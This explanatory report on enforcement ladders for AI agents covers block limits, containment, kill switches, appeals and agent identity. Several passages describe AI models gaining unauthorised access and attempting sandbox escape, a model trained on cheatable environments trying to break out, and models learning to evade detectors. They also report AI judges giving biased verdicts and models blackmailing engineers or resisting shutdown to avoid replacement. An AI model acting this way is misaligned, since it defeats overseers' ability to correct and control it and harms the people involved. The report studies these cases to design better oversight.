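Suppose that after each wrongful block, the next call has a 30% chance of being wrongly blocked too. In a session of 1,000 calls, a run of wrongful blocks will start about four times, and each run has a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of reaching at least three. About 30% of sessions will therefore have three wrongful blocks in a row. The assumed 30% chance of a repeat is only an illustration, but operators can measure the real figure from their own logs.

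How much this matters depends on what the limit triggers. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now returns to manual approvals when an interactive session reaches either limit, so a false alarm delays the user by a few minutes. An unattended session ends instead. On the 30% assumption, a company running 1,000-call jobs overnight would lose almost a third of them.

A limit on consecutive blocks also doesn't reliably catch a dangerous agent. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous calls and its misses are independent, three dangerous calls in a row reach a limit of three only 57% of the time. In the other 43% of cases, at least one call goes through.

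### Restrictions short of suspension

The four containment levels in MI9, the framework from Barclays and Columbia, let an agent continue with part of its work. For the invoice agent, they might look like this:

| Level | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Everything, but a person checks high-risk payments |
| Planning intervention | Finish the current batch, but start no new one until someone has reviewed the agent |
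| Tool restriction | Read and match invoices, but not pay them |
| Isolation | Pay invoices in a simulated bank, where no money moves |

Wang and colleagues point out that a restriction may also have to cover any agents the restricted agent has delegated work to. Otherwise, an invoice agent that can no longer make payments could ask another agent to make them.

Isolation lets the operator see whether the agent would still pay a forged invoice, but the agent's notes will list payments that never happened. Unless the operator deletes those notes before restoring the agent, the agent may treat unpaid suppliers as paid.

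Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 scenarios generated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also judged the results under different instructions. MI9 detected 99.8% of the violations and scored 0.58 for the share of attempts it blocked while the agent was running. These figures don't show whether graduated containment does less damage than immediate suspension, so the claim that it does is supported only by argument.

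The argument is good because stopping an agent partway through a task can cause harm. Suppose a trading agent buys shares and is about to make a second trade to protect the bank if their price falls. If the operator stops it between the two trades, the bank bears the whole risk. Suspending an agent that oversees risk could also leave an entire trading desk unsupervised.

The invoice agent has a similar weak point after the bank accepts a payment and before the agent records it. If the operator stops the agent there, it may pay the same invoice again when it restarts. The suspension should therefore normally wait until the agent has recorded the current payment. If that payment is the suspicious one, the system should stop it before it reaches the bank. Someone also needs a list of the remaining invoices, because they will still fall due.

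### Violations that skip the ladder

Google's advertising service uses a ladder for most repeated violations. In *Egregious violation*, Rijo (2026) describes its steps as a warning, a three-day hold, a seven-day hold and then suspension. Each strike expires after 90 days. But Google immediately suspends advertisers for "egregious" violations, such as selling counterfeit goods, distributing malware or opening new accounts to evade a suspension.

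Google says an egregious violation often reflects an advertiser's whole business, or is so severe that the company can't risk another. It reserves immediate suspension for cases where nothing else would adequately prevent the harm. Deciding which violations qualify is partly a matter of judgement. Rijo notes that dishonest pricing leads to immediate suspension in Google's Merchant Center, which runs shopping listings, but only to a seven-day warning in Google Ads.

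The seriousness of a violation alone doesn't justify suspending an AI agent. If the invoice agent tries to pay a company on a sanctions list, a block prevents the harm completely, and the cause may be an outdated supplier register. But if the agent edits the register so that a refused payment will go through, the operator can no longer trust the information that other blocks depend on, even if the amount is trivial. That agent should go straight to suspension, as should one that disables its own logging or forges an approval.

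Anthropic applies this approach to models in test environments. When its live classifier, described earlier, detects an escape attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built the classifier after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The company had been relying largely on the test environment's configuration to contain the models, so one that got past it faced few other safeguards. Ending a test also wastes much less useful work than suspending an agent that pays suppliers.

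Immediate suspension would be a poor response to ordinary blocks. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms would end about 98% of 1,000-call sessions. Keeping that figure to 1% would require a detector that wrongly flags only about one harmless call in 100,000. A trigger for immediate suspension therefore has to be narrow, such as an attempt to write to the log file.

Immediate suspension needn't imply that the agent is to blame. Google temporarily suspends an advertiser's account if it detects someone else trying to access it, to protect the owner from unauthorised charges. An operator could likewise suspend an agent that seems to be following instructions planted in an email.

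### Knight Capital

Financial markets probably have the longest experience with automatic stops for software, and one of their most instructive failures happened at a firm without an automatic stop. On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its order-routing software malfunctioned for 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, America's securities regulator, describes what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

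Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight routing servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in new customer orders happened to activate it. The program was supposed to break a customer's order into smaller ones and stop once it had filled the total, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the part that kept count. The program therefore kept sending orders, and 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades.

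Staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the router and described an error. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. No software enforced the account's $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If they had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second, so even an attentive person could not have enforced the limit.

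Engineers then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program on those servers too. If they had disconnected the router first, their wrong guess would have done no further damage, but Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect it.

An automatic stop could have worked without identifying the fault. The SEC suggests comparing the orders that leave the router with those that enter it, and millions leaving after only 212 had entered would have been an obvious mismatch. The invoice agent could have a similar check. If payments in an hour exceed the value of the invoices received, the system should stop paying, even if nobody yet knows the cause.

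### Kill switches in trading rules

European law requires automatic stops for trading software. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) makes firms limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches the limit, the trading system must shut off automatically and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Each firm chooses its own limit, and the operator of an AI agent has to make the same kind of choice.

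Firms must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, calls this essential, particularly when an algorithm isn't behaving as expected. A firm has to be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader or client responsible, so it can cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

A kill switch can't undo completed trades, so it would have limited Knight's loss only if a person or software had triggered it early. The regulation therefore requires alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Firms must also be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, have another way to manage the positions left behind, and test these arrangements every year.

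An operator could adapt most of this for an invoice agent. Suspending the agent stops new payments, but the company may already have payments scheduled with the bank for the next morning. The switch should cancel or hold those too, and staff should practise using it.

### Expiry and proof of repair

A suspended agent does no work, so it produces no evidence that it has improved. The operator needs some other reason to restore it.

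In *Institutional AI*'s simulated market, a suspended firm returned after a fixed time. A fined firm could earn a credit by behaving competitively for two consecutive rounds, then use it to lower its fine by one level. It could hold up to three credits, which lost their value over time. It could not lower its fine while the market remained too concentrated. The threshold was equivalent to one of the two firms producing about 77% of a product.

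*Institutional AI* reports that firms earned 30 credits and used 24 across 90 runs. There were only 12 suspensions, so the experiment offers little evidence about how firms behave after one ends. Letting a suspension expire is reasonable if the cause is likely to pass, such as an outage that made the agent resubmit payments, but waiting a week won't fix a flaw in the agent.

Anthropic trains its models on simulated tasks called environments. In April 2026, during an overhaul of these environments, it froze changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated each one only after it had been repaired and recertified. But in some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments had stayed in use for longer than they should have.

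If an invoice agent accepted a forged email, proof of repair should cover more than that one email. Knight made too narrow a repair before its disaster. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote live prices. The firm changed that system and added a checklist item, but didn't examine whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

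A useful test would include many forgeries that differ in wording, supplier and amount. If the repaired agent still accepted 1% of them, it would have only a 5% chance of rejecting 300 in a row. Rejecting all 300 is therefore good evidence that it accepts fewer than 1%, provided the test forgeries resemble those it will meet. For equally good evidence that it accepts fewer than one in 1,000, the operator would need it to reject about 3,000 in a row.

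### Probation

Probation lets the agent show that it is reliable on real work while someone limits the damage it could do. For instance, the agent could prepare payments as usual, with a clerk approving each one.

Suppose the operator thinks there is an even chance that the repair failed. As in the earlier example, the detector flags 5% of a faulty agent's tasks and 0.5% of a sound one's. After 64 tasks without a flag, the chance that the agent is faulty falls to about 5%. If a clerk spends six minutes on each payment, 64 tasks take about six and a half hours of work.

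But 27% of sound agents would get at least one flag in those 64 tasks. One flag should therefore extend the probation or lead to a closer look, instead of automatically suspending the agent again. The clerk should also look for mistakes the detector didn't flag, because a detector that missed the original problem could miss it again.

### Appeals

An agent may also need to be restored because it did nothing wrong. Meta's suspensions of people's accounts show how badly restoration can fail when the appeal repeats the original mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that in March 2026 Meta gave AI more responsibility for both judging violations and handling appeals.

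That month, Meta flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. Hanson ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected her appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of them. She sent identity documents and contacted Meta staff, but recovered the accounts only after the *New York Times* intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

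Meta says its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper raised. Even if the new tools make better first decisions, these figures don't measure how often appeals correct wrong ones. A model that reviews the same evidence in the same way will tend to repeat its error. In Rodney's case, a useful review would have checked for signs of a hacked account as well as looking at the material again.

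An operator reviewing an agent's suspension should seek new evidence, for example by calling the supplier or checking the bank's own records. The agent's explanation may help the reviewer find that evidence, but shouldn't count as evidence itself, because a language model can easily produce a convincing excuse. The staff who depend on the agent should be able to request a review, and the reviewer should not be the person who ordered the suspension.

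The review also needs a deadline. Google gives advertisers at least six months to appeal and reinstates them only in compelling circumstances, such as a mistake. That may be sensible for keeping fraudsters out, but the invoice agent's suspension costs €3,000 a week, so the company should aim to review it the same day.

If the reviewer finds that the suspension was a mistake, the operator should remove the false flags from the agent's count and correct whatever produced them. Meta reinstated one influencer, banned him again days later over copyright, and then had to reinstate him a second time.

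## Who is held to account: the agent, the model, the operator or the developer

Before adding a flag to a record or removing one, an operator has to decide whose record it is. The candidates for the invoice agent are the running instance (one copy of the agent, with its current conversation and notes), the model version it runs on, the company that operates it, and the developer that trained the model.

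| | Does it persist? | Does it remember a penalty? | Can it repair the fault? | Does it have something to lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | Often only until the task ends | Only if software saves its notes or puts the record in its prompt | Seldom, though it may correct a single action | No |
| Model version | Until the developer retires it | No, because use doesn't change it | No | No |
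| Operator | Usually for years | Yes, through its staff and files | It can change the instructions, data and permissions, or switch models | Money, access and legal standing |
| Developer | Usually for years | Yes | It can change the model | Customers, reputation and fines |

Stopping the instance or the model version is useful, but penalising either achieves little. In the simulated town, the agent that received nearly all the sanctions carried on as before.

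The operator and the developer can both respond to a penalty, but each can repair only part of the system. Only the developer can retrain the model, but it can't correct the operator's supplier register and may not hear about a fault unless the operator reports it. So whoever runs an enforcement ladder has to decide separately what to stop and whom to hold responsible.

### An agent that restarts with no memory

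Suppose the company limits the invoice agent to €5,000 a payment and writes the limit in the agent's notes. If a restart wipes the notes, the limit disappears too. Johnson therefore argues that sanctions on agents without memory have to be access controls that the system enforces. The company should store the limit in the software that passes payments to the bank.

Johnson's protocol, *Deliberative Curation*, uses the same ladder whether or not an agent remembers earlier penalties. It starts with warnings, then limits how often the agent may act, then suspends some of its privileges, and eventually bans it. An operator who notices the early penalties can repair the agent before the later ones, but otherwise the ladder only contains the damage. If an agent makes 100 contributions a day and five are harmful, limiting it to ten contributions a day will reduce the harmful ones to only about one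 every two days.

Agents and operators can look up their standing at any time, and Johnson doesn't accept ignorance of it as a defence. That is reasonable for operators, but an agent that has forgotten its last sanction may not think to check, so putting the record in the agent's prompt is safer.

The protocol notifies the operator only at the higher levels, which seems too late if the agent forgets its warnings.

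An operator can also report its own agent as malfunctioning, which can put the agent straight into quarantine. If the operator hasn't repaired it by a deadline, the agent moves to the ordinary ladder. This gives operators a reason to report faults early without letting them use quarantine to avoid sanctions forever.

### Fifty agents with the same fault

Suppose a company runs 50 invoice agents on one model, and each handles 100 payments a day. The detector wrongly flags 0.5% of payments, so each agent averages one false flag every two days, and the 50 together average about 25 a day. Then the developer updates the model and the flag rate doubles.

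Each agent now gets about one flag a day, but a shared record for the model shows about 50. If flags are independent, an alarm set at 40 flags a day would go off on about 94% of days after the update and on about one in 300 ordinary days.

Even if separate ladders detected this fault, the company might suspend 50 agents one by one without fixing the cause. It would do better to suspend the model version by returning all the agents to the previous one, if the developer still offers it. It could then test both versions on the flagged payments. If only the new version gets them wrong, the update is probably at fault. If both do, the company should check what else the agents share, such as their instructions.

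IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singaporean regulator, recommends introducing agents gradually. The same approach works for updates. If the company tried the new version on five agents for a week, it would see about 35 flags instead of the usual 17 or 18, while exposing only a tenth of its payments to the update.

### A suspended agent that returns under a new name

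An operator can replace a suspended agent with an identical one in minutes. If the company's own ladder suspended the agent, the company gains little by doing this, because the copy has the same fault. The problem is more serious when somebody else runs the ladder, such as a bank that receives instructions from many companies' agents. Ford and Strauss, computer scientists at MIT, argue that accountability online usually fails because identities are disposable and a banned user can open another account, not because identities are anonymous.

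Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed how the ability to change names easily harms everyone else. In their model, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Both get 1 point if they cooperate and 0 if they cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up the past actions taken under any name. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

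If names are permanent, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cheat anyone who broke the rule in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else. A player who cheats gains one extra point now but must accept being cheated in the next round, and so loses two points (−1 instead of 1). Cheating therefore brings no net gain on average if the player has at least an even chance of staying for another round.

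If players can change names freely, the cheat can take a new one each round and collect two points every time, because partners cooperate with apparent newcomers. Established players can prevent this by cheating every newcomer once, so that a new name is no better than a bad reputation. But this also penalizes honest newcomers. When one meets an established player, the newcomer gets two points fewer than if both had cooperated and the established player gets one more, so together they are a point worse off.

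If players instead trusted all newcomers until anyone cheated, and then all cheated forever, a single mistake would end cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes or a few malicious players, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than making newcomers accept worse treatment at first.

Johnson's protocol includes dues of this kind. A new agent's vote has the minimum weight, it can't review other agents' work, and its contributions receive extra scrutiny. But these limits apply to each identity, not to the person behind it. If a newcomer's vote counts for a tenth of a trusted agent's, 31 newcomers can outvote three trusted agents, and one person can create 31 almost for free. Johnson therefore also recommends limiting the creation of identities and making operators pay to register.

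To discourage replacement, the dues must cost more than the penalty an operator escapes by replacing its agent. In the earlier example, a week's suspension cost the invoice company €3,000, and restricting the agent to small payments to established suppliers cost €600 a week. If a bank applied that restriction to every new agent for four weeks, the company could replace its suspended agent for €2,400, which is cheaper than waiting. A six-week restriction would raise the cost of replacement to €3,600, so the company would do better to wait. But every honest company would also lose €3,600 on each new agent.

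The bank can avoid most of that burden by keeping a record for the company as well as for each agent. A replacement agent then inherits its predecessor's suspension. Only new companies have to prove themselves, so a company with a good record can add agents without doing so again.

### Identifiers for agents

Friedman and Resnick propose an identifier that a person can obtain only once in each community. It would let people keep their real names private without letting them escape their reputations. Issuing one identifier per agent wouldn't have the same effect, because an operator can make as many agents as it likes, so the identifier has to lead back to whoever is responsible for the agents.

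In its January 2026 edition, IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity and, where necessary, linking it to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Organisations should record whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular person. As a rule, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

IMDA notes that existing identity systems typically grant fixed permissions and assume one individual behind each login, so they work poorly when an agent serves several people or creates sub-agents. In the updated edition from May, IMDA also warns of "agent sprawl", the uncontrolled spread of agents that nobody manages centrally, and an operator can't reliably suspend an agent it has lost track of.

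For enforcement, the identifier should also point to a description of the agent, including its model version, instructions and tools. If a new agent differs from a suspended one only in name, the software can block it from starting. If someone has also changed one sentence of the instructions, the operator should treat the new agent as the suspended one until it passes the tests for restoration.

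Other companies may not trust a record that the operator keeps, since the operator has a reason to hide violations. Hyland-Wood and colleagues propose a shared record, in which agents sign every action and each company checks the entries for itself. They tested it in their simulated town by dividing the agents among three organisations. When one organisation ran a central record dishonestly, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. With the shared record, the same cheating produced no crimes or false convictions in ten runs, although the agents could not attack the record system itself.

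### A sound agent misled by somebody else

Someone other than the agent, model, operator or developer can also cause a violation. Suppose a fraudster forges an email that 60% of sound agents and 90% of faulty ones would accept. If 1% of agents are faulty, accepting the email raises the chance that a given agent is faulty to only about 1.5%, whereas an ordinary flag in the earlier example raised it to 9%.

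This is poor evidence for a long suspension. The company should still hold payments to recently changed accounts, and record the violation against the sender so that other agents treat that sender's next email with suspicion.

The company may still be responsible for letting an email change where its money goes. The developer may be too, if its model is unusually easy to mislead. The company can test this by giving the same email to agents that run on other models. If most of them also accept it, changing models won't help much, and the company needs a payment check that doesn't depend on the email.

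### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places its duties on people and organisations, not on agents or models. It calls the operator a "deployer". A "provider" is whoever puts an AI system or model on the market, so the provider of an agent may be a software firm that builds on another developer's model.

Three of the Act's duties for high-risk systems resemble parts of an enforcement ladder:

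- **Human oversight (Article 14):** Providers must design the system so that a person can interrupt it and bring it to a safe halt.
- **Monitoring and suspension (Article 26):** Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system and must monitor how it works. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.
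- **Incident reporting (Article 73):** Providers must report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The first two duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It set no new date for incident reporting, but it postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so the reporting duty will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

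Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An operator that regularly changes its agent's model or tools could lose the exemption. An agent that screens job applicants would be covered by the high-risk rules, but the invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, so suspending it would be up to the company.

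The July 2026 regulation also gives the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, graduated powers over certain AI systems, including those a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), lists this larger enforcement role among the main changes. The AI Office can start by requesting information from the company, which may decline the request. It can then make the request compulsory or inspect the company's premises. It can also accept binding commitments to fix a problem. If it finds a breach, it can order changes and impose a fine.

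A company that still doesn't comply can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €365 million, that is up to €50,000 a day. The scheme resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, and it applies to companies that can remember a penalty and change what they do.

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, which most current agents are built on. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the July changes did not postpone the obligations on these models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers suit a dangerous fault shared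 by thousands of agents, because one order can reach all of them, but they are no use against a single company's badly written instructions.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's guidance covers ordinary agents such as the invoice agent, but it is voluntary. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations are still legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they buy from someone else.

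IMDA recommends procedures for taking a malfunctioning agent offline. It also suggests dividing responsibility within the organisation. Senior managers decide what agents may be used for and how to escalate problems, product teams test and monitor the agents, security teams look for weaknesses, and users report faults. At the invoice company, the finance director might set the payment limit and a product manager might be responsible for fixing the agent. The clerk who notices a forged invoice at 5 p.m. also needs to know who can suspend the agent that evening.

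If the company buys the agent, the supplier may be the only one who can repair it. IMDA advises settling each side's obligations in the contract and checking that the product has adequate controls, such as separate identities for agents and logs of their tool calls. For the invoice agent, the contract should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, and let the company stop the agent without the supplier's help. If a product lacks adequate controls, IMDA suggests finding an alternative or narrowing the agent's use. For example, the company could let the agent prepare payments but have a clerk send them.

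## How ladders are gamed, misused or left unused

A ladder can fail even when the operator has chosen sensible rungs and put someone in charge of them. Someone may keep each violation just small enough to avoid triggering a response. The enforcer may cheat, or staff may fail to escalate when they should. The prospect of suspension might even make an agent behave worse.

### Conduct just below a threshold

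American banks must report customers who deposit or withdraw more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. The limit is public, so people who want to avoid a report split their cash into smaller deposits, which is called structuring. AUSTRAC, Australia's financial-crime agency, describes a retailer who made 28 deposits of A$9,500 into a credit card account. He structured more than A$2.5 million in deposits over five years. Police investigated only after a bank reported his behaviour as suspicious.

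The invoice agent's €50,000 limit creates the same incentive. A fraudster who knows the limit has a reason to ask for €49,000, and an employee in a hurry may ask a supplier to bill one job in two parts. The agent could also start splitting payments because smaller ones go through.

Raising the threshold for reporting cash transactions would reduce paperwork, but people could still split their deposits to stay under the new limit. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that the US threshold had not changed since the 1970s, although inflation had greatly reduced its real value. The number of reports had risen by about 62% since 2002, and law enforcement used only a small portion of them. The US Treasury is now considering higher thresholds and more allowance for long-standing customers, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

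A cumulative limit works better. The American rule already adds up each day's cash, but FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime agency, notes that banks don't have to combine $9,900 deposits made on different days. Purpose therefore also matters under the law. FinCEN (2025) defines structuring as splitting transactions to evade the reporting rules, whatever the amounts or number of days. A deposit near $10,000 doesn't by itself require a suspicious activity report, which protects a restaurant that happens to take $9,500 on a Saturday.

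An AI agent's purpose is harder to establish, so the operator should track total payments to each supplier. A 30-day total would catch the split €60,000 invoice whatever the agent's reason for splitting it. It would also catch an honest supplier that bills €20,000 a week, so reaching the limit should lead to a review rather than a penalty.

The total also has to cover every route a transaction can take. FinCEN's *Structuring and Tax Charges* describes the head of a charity who made over 100 cash transactions of less than $10,000, sometimes at several branches in a day. Investigators found him by reviewing filings from several institutions. Similarly, a company with 50 invoice agents needs one total per supplier across all 50 agents.

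Random checks make splitting less attractive. Suppose the chance that a person reviews a payment equals its amount divided by €50,000, so that a €5,000 payment has a 10% chance and anything from €50,000 up is certain to be reviewed:

| How someone splits €60,000 | Chance of review for each payment | Chance that a person reviews at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 payments of €30,000 | 60% | 84% |
| 6 payments of €10,000 | 20% | 74% |
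| 60 payments of €1,000 | 2% | 70% |

The chance of at least one review stays at about 70% or more, however finely someone splits the money. If the agent pays €4 million a month in amounts below the limit, the scheme produces about 80 reviews, or eight hours of work at six minutes each. But a single forged invoice for €5,000 has a 90% chance of escaping review, so the company still needs its other fraud checks.

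The operator can safely publish this rule, because knowing it doesn't tell anyone which payments will be reviewed. Keeping a fixed limit secret is less useful, since staff and suppliers will work it out from the payments that get held. Secrecy also makes the limit harder for honest people to follow. A reasonable compromise is to publish the limits and the consequences of splitting payments, and keep only the random selection secret.

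Gaming can also leave a pattern in the records. Nershi (2024), in *How Strong are AML Regulations in Practice*, used bunching estimation on transactions from over 60 cryptocurrency exchanges and found that levels of suspicious activity varied significantly between countries. This method compares the number of transactions near a limit with the number expected without the limit. If the invoice agent usually makes 10 payments a month between €45,000 and €50,000 and suddenly makes 30, someone should find out why.

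Training can teach a model to evade a detector. When Anthropic added a classifier for escape attempts to its training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. An operator that trains an agent to trigger fewer flags takes a similar risk, because the agent may learn to evade the detector instead of learning not to commit violations.

### Dishonest enforcers

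Whoever keeps the record and judges the reports can also abuse that power. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, a dishonest organisation checked every action, kept the only log and ruled on every report. The experimenters had programmed it to let its own agents commit crimes, delete the evidence and regularly file false reports against the other two organisations' agents.

Over five runs, Anchor committed all 71 resulting crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation. Victims and witnesses filed 42 complaints, and the host upheld none. By contrast, each of its own 55 false reports led to a penalty for an innocent agent.

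The shared record prevented this because an action could go ahead only if both of the other organisations accepted it, and the accused agent's organisation had no say in whether a report was proven. In five runs with the same cheating, the honest organisations refused all 79 attempted crimes that the cheating organisation tried to let through.

These results follow from the design, as the experimenters acknowledge, but the agents' reactions were less predictable. The experimenters expected the victims to stop reporting, but agents of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. They retaliated no more than they did under an honest host, and no agent proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents. At least with this model, an operator can't rely on agents to deal with a corrupt enforcer.

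A company that runs only its own agents would gain little from a shared record, because an honest central host also prevented every crime in the experiment. Sharing also carries a risk, because each organisation can veto the others' actions, and the experiment didn't test a cheat that blocked legitimate work. For a bank that judges many companies' agents, a simpler safeguard may be enough, in which each company keeps signed copies of its agents' instructions and someone outside the bank hears appeals. A report should lead to an inquiry, with no penalty until evidence from someone other than the reporter confirms it.

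An AI judge can also give false verdicts. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges 18 transcripts and asked whether the Claude model in each had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was always no, because the model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds.

Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 86% of the time when the prompt said that a "no" would help train future models not to refuse, and 17% of the time when it said that a "yes" would. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74% and 3%. Four judges from other developers were wrong 1% to 14% of the time when the prompt said that a "no" would have that effect. But the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models often treat as morally important, so other judges might be just as biased on other subjects.

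A stricter definition of non-compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong answers as a judge from 86% to 7%, but another 76% of its responses contained no valid answer, mostly because it refused to answer. An operator therefore needs someone to handle the cases that the judge declines.

The experiment concerned training, so it doesn't show that a judge would protect another agent from suspension. An operator can still avoid telling the judge what a flag will lead to, but this isn't a complete fix, since Mythos Preview was wrong 28% of the time even without that information. The operator should also test the judge on cases where the right answer is known.

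### Escalation that never happens

Responsive regulation depends on firms believing that the regulator will escalate if necessary, but some regulators almost never do. A 1977 law allowed America's Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) to take tougher action against mines with a pattern of serious violations. According to *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010), by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, the agency took almost 13 years to write the regulations, which restricted its power more than the law did. It had issued only one notice, in 2008, and didn't enforce it after a review commission changed some of the underlying citations.

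In 2007 the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) began using software to identify potential repeat violators. A software error left the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia off the list, and in April 2010 an explosion there killed 29 miners. According to Schmidt's *Fed report warns of MSHA POV issues*, regulators had also wrongly removed ten other coal mines from the list. Nobody can know whether listing Upper Big Branch would have prevented the explosion, but the error shows that staff may not notice when an automatic trigger fails to go off. An operator should periodically test the trigger with an artificial record that ought to cause a suspension.

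People can also dismiss a trigger that works, as Anthropic's reviewers did when they rejected correct warnings about flawed training environments. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide on each warning.

To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The company thinks flaws that remained in its real training may have contributed to its security incidents that summer.

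Anthropic doesn't say how many flags its reviewers wrongly dismissed, or why. The backlog may be one reason, and incentives could be another. A reviewer who upholds a flag immediately creates work for a colleague, whereas the harm from dismissing it may appear months later, if at all. At the invoice company, a clerk who suspends the agent will hear from unpaid suppliers within days but get no credit for any fraud the suspension prevents.

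Anthropic's remedy is to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag while making the flags more accurate. Both changes are necessary, because stricter criteria alone would make reviewers uphold more false alarms. An operator could also require a written reason for each dismissal. FinCEN doesn't require banks to document a decision not to report suspicious activity, and says a short statement is usually enough for banks that choose to. A one-sentence reason is little work for the reviewer and gives a second person something to check. If 10% of dismissals are wrong, a random sample of 30 to recheck has a 96% chance of including at least one mistake.

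For the most serious triggers, the operator can have the suspension take effect by default unless a named person cancels it and gives a reason. This is sensible only for triggers with few false alarms.

### Whether the threat of shutdown makes agents worse

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 AI models from several developers in fictional scenarios, and some blackmailed people to avoid being replaced (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). In one scenario, the model read emails revealing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

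Anthropic deliberately left the models a choice between failure and harm, and noted that real deployments usually offer other options. But The Decoder reports that many models chose blackmail even without a conflict with their goals, when the company in the scenario was simply replacing them for performance reasons.

Another set of experiments suggests that unclear instructions can explain some resistance to shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models were told that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling them to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown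 took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated shutdown resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. They also eliminated it by telling the models that they were being shut down so a more capable system could replace them. If the resistance came simply from a drive to survive, that reason should have increased it. Thorstad concludes that these tests are weak evidence that models resist when both the request and the reason are clear.

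Developers have also reduced blackmail through training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) attribute the 2025 results largely to safety training that consisted mostly of conversations and didn't cover agents using tools. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Examples of an AI advising people about their own dilemmas worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

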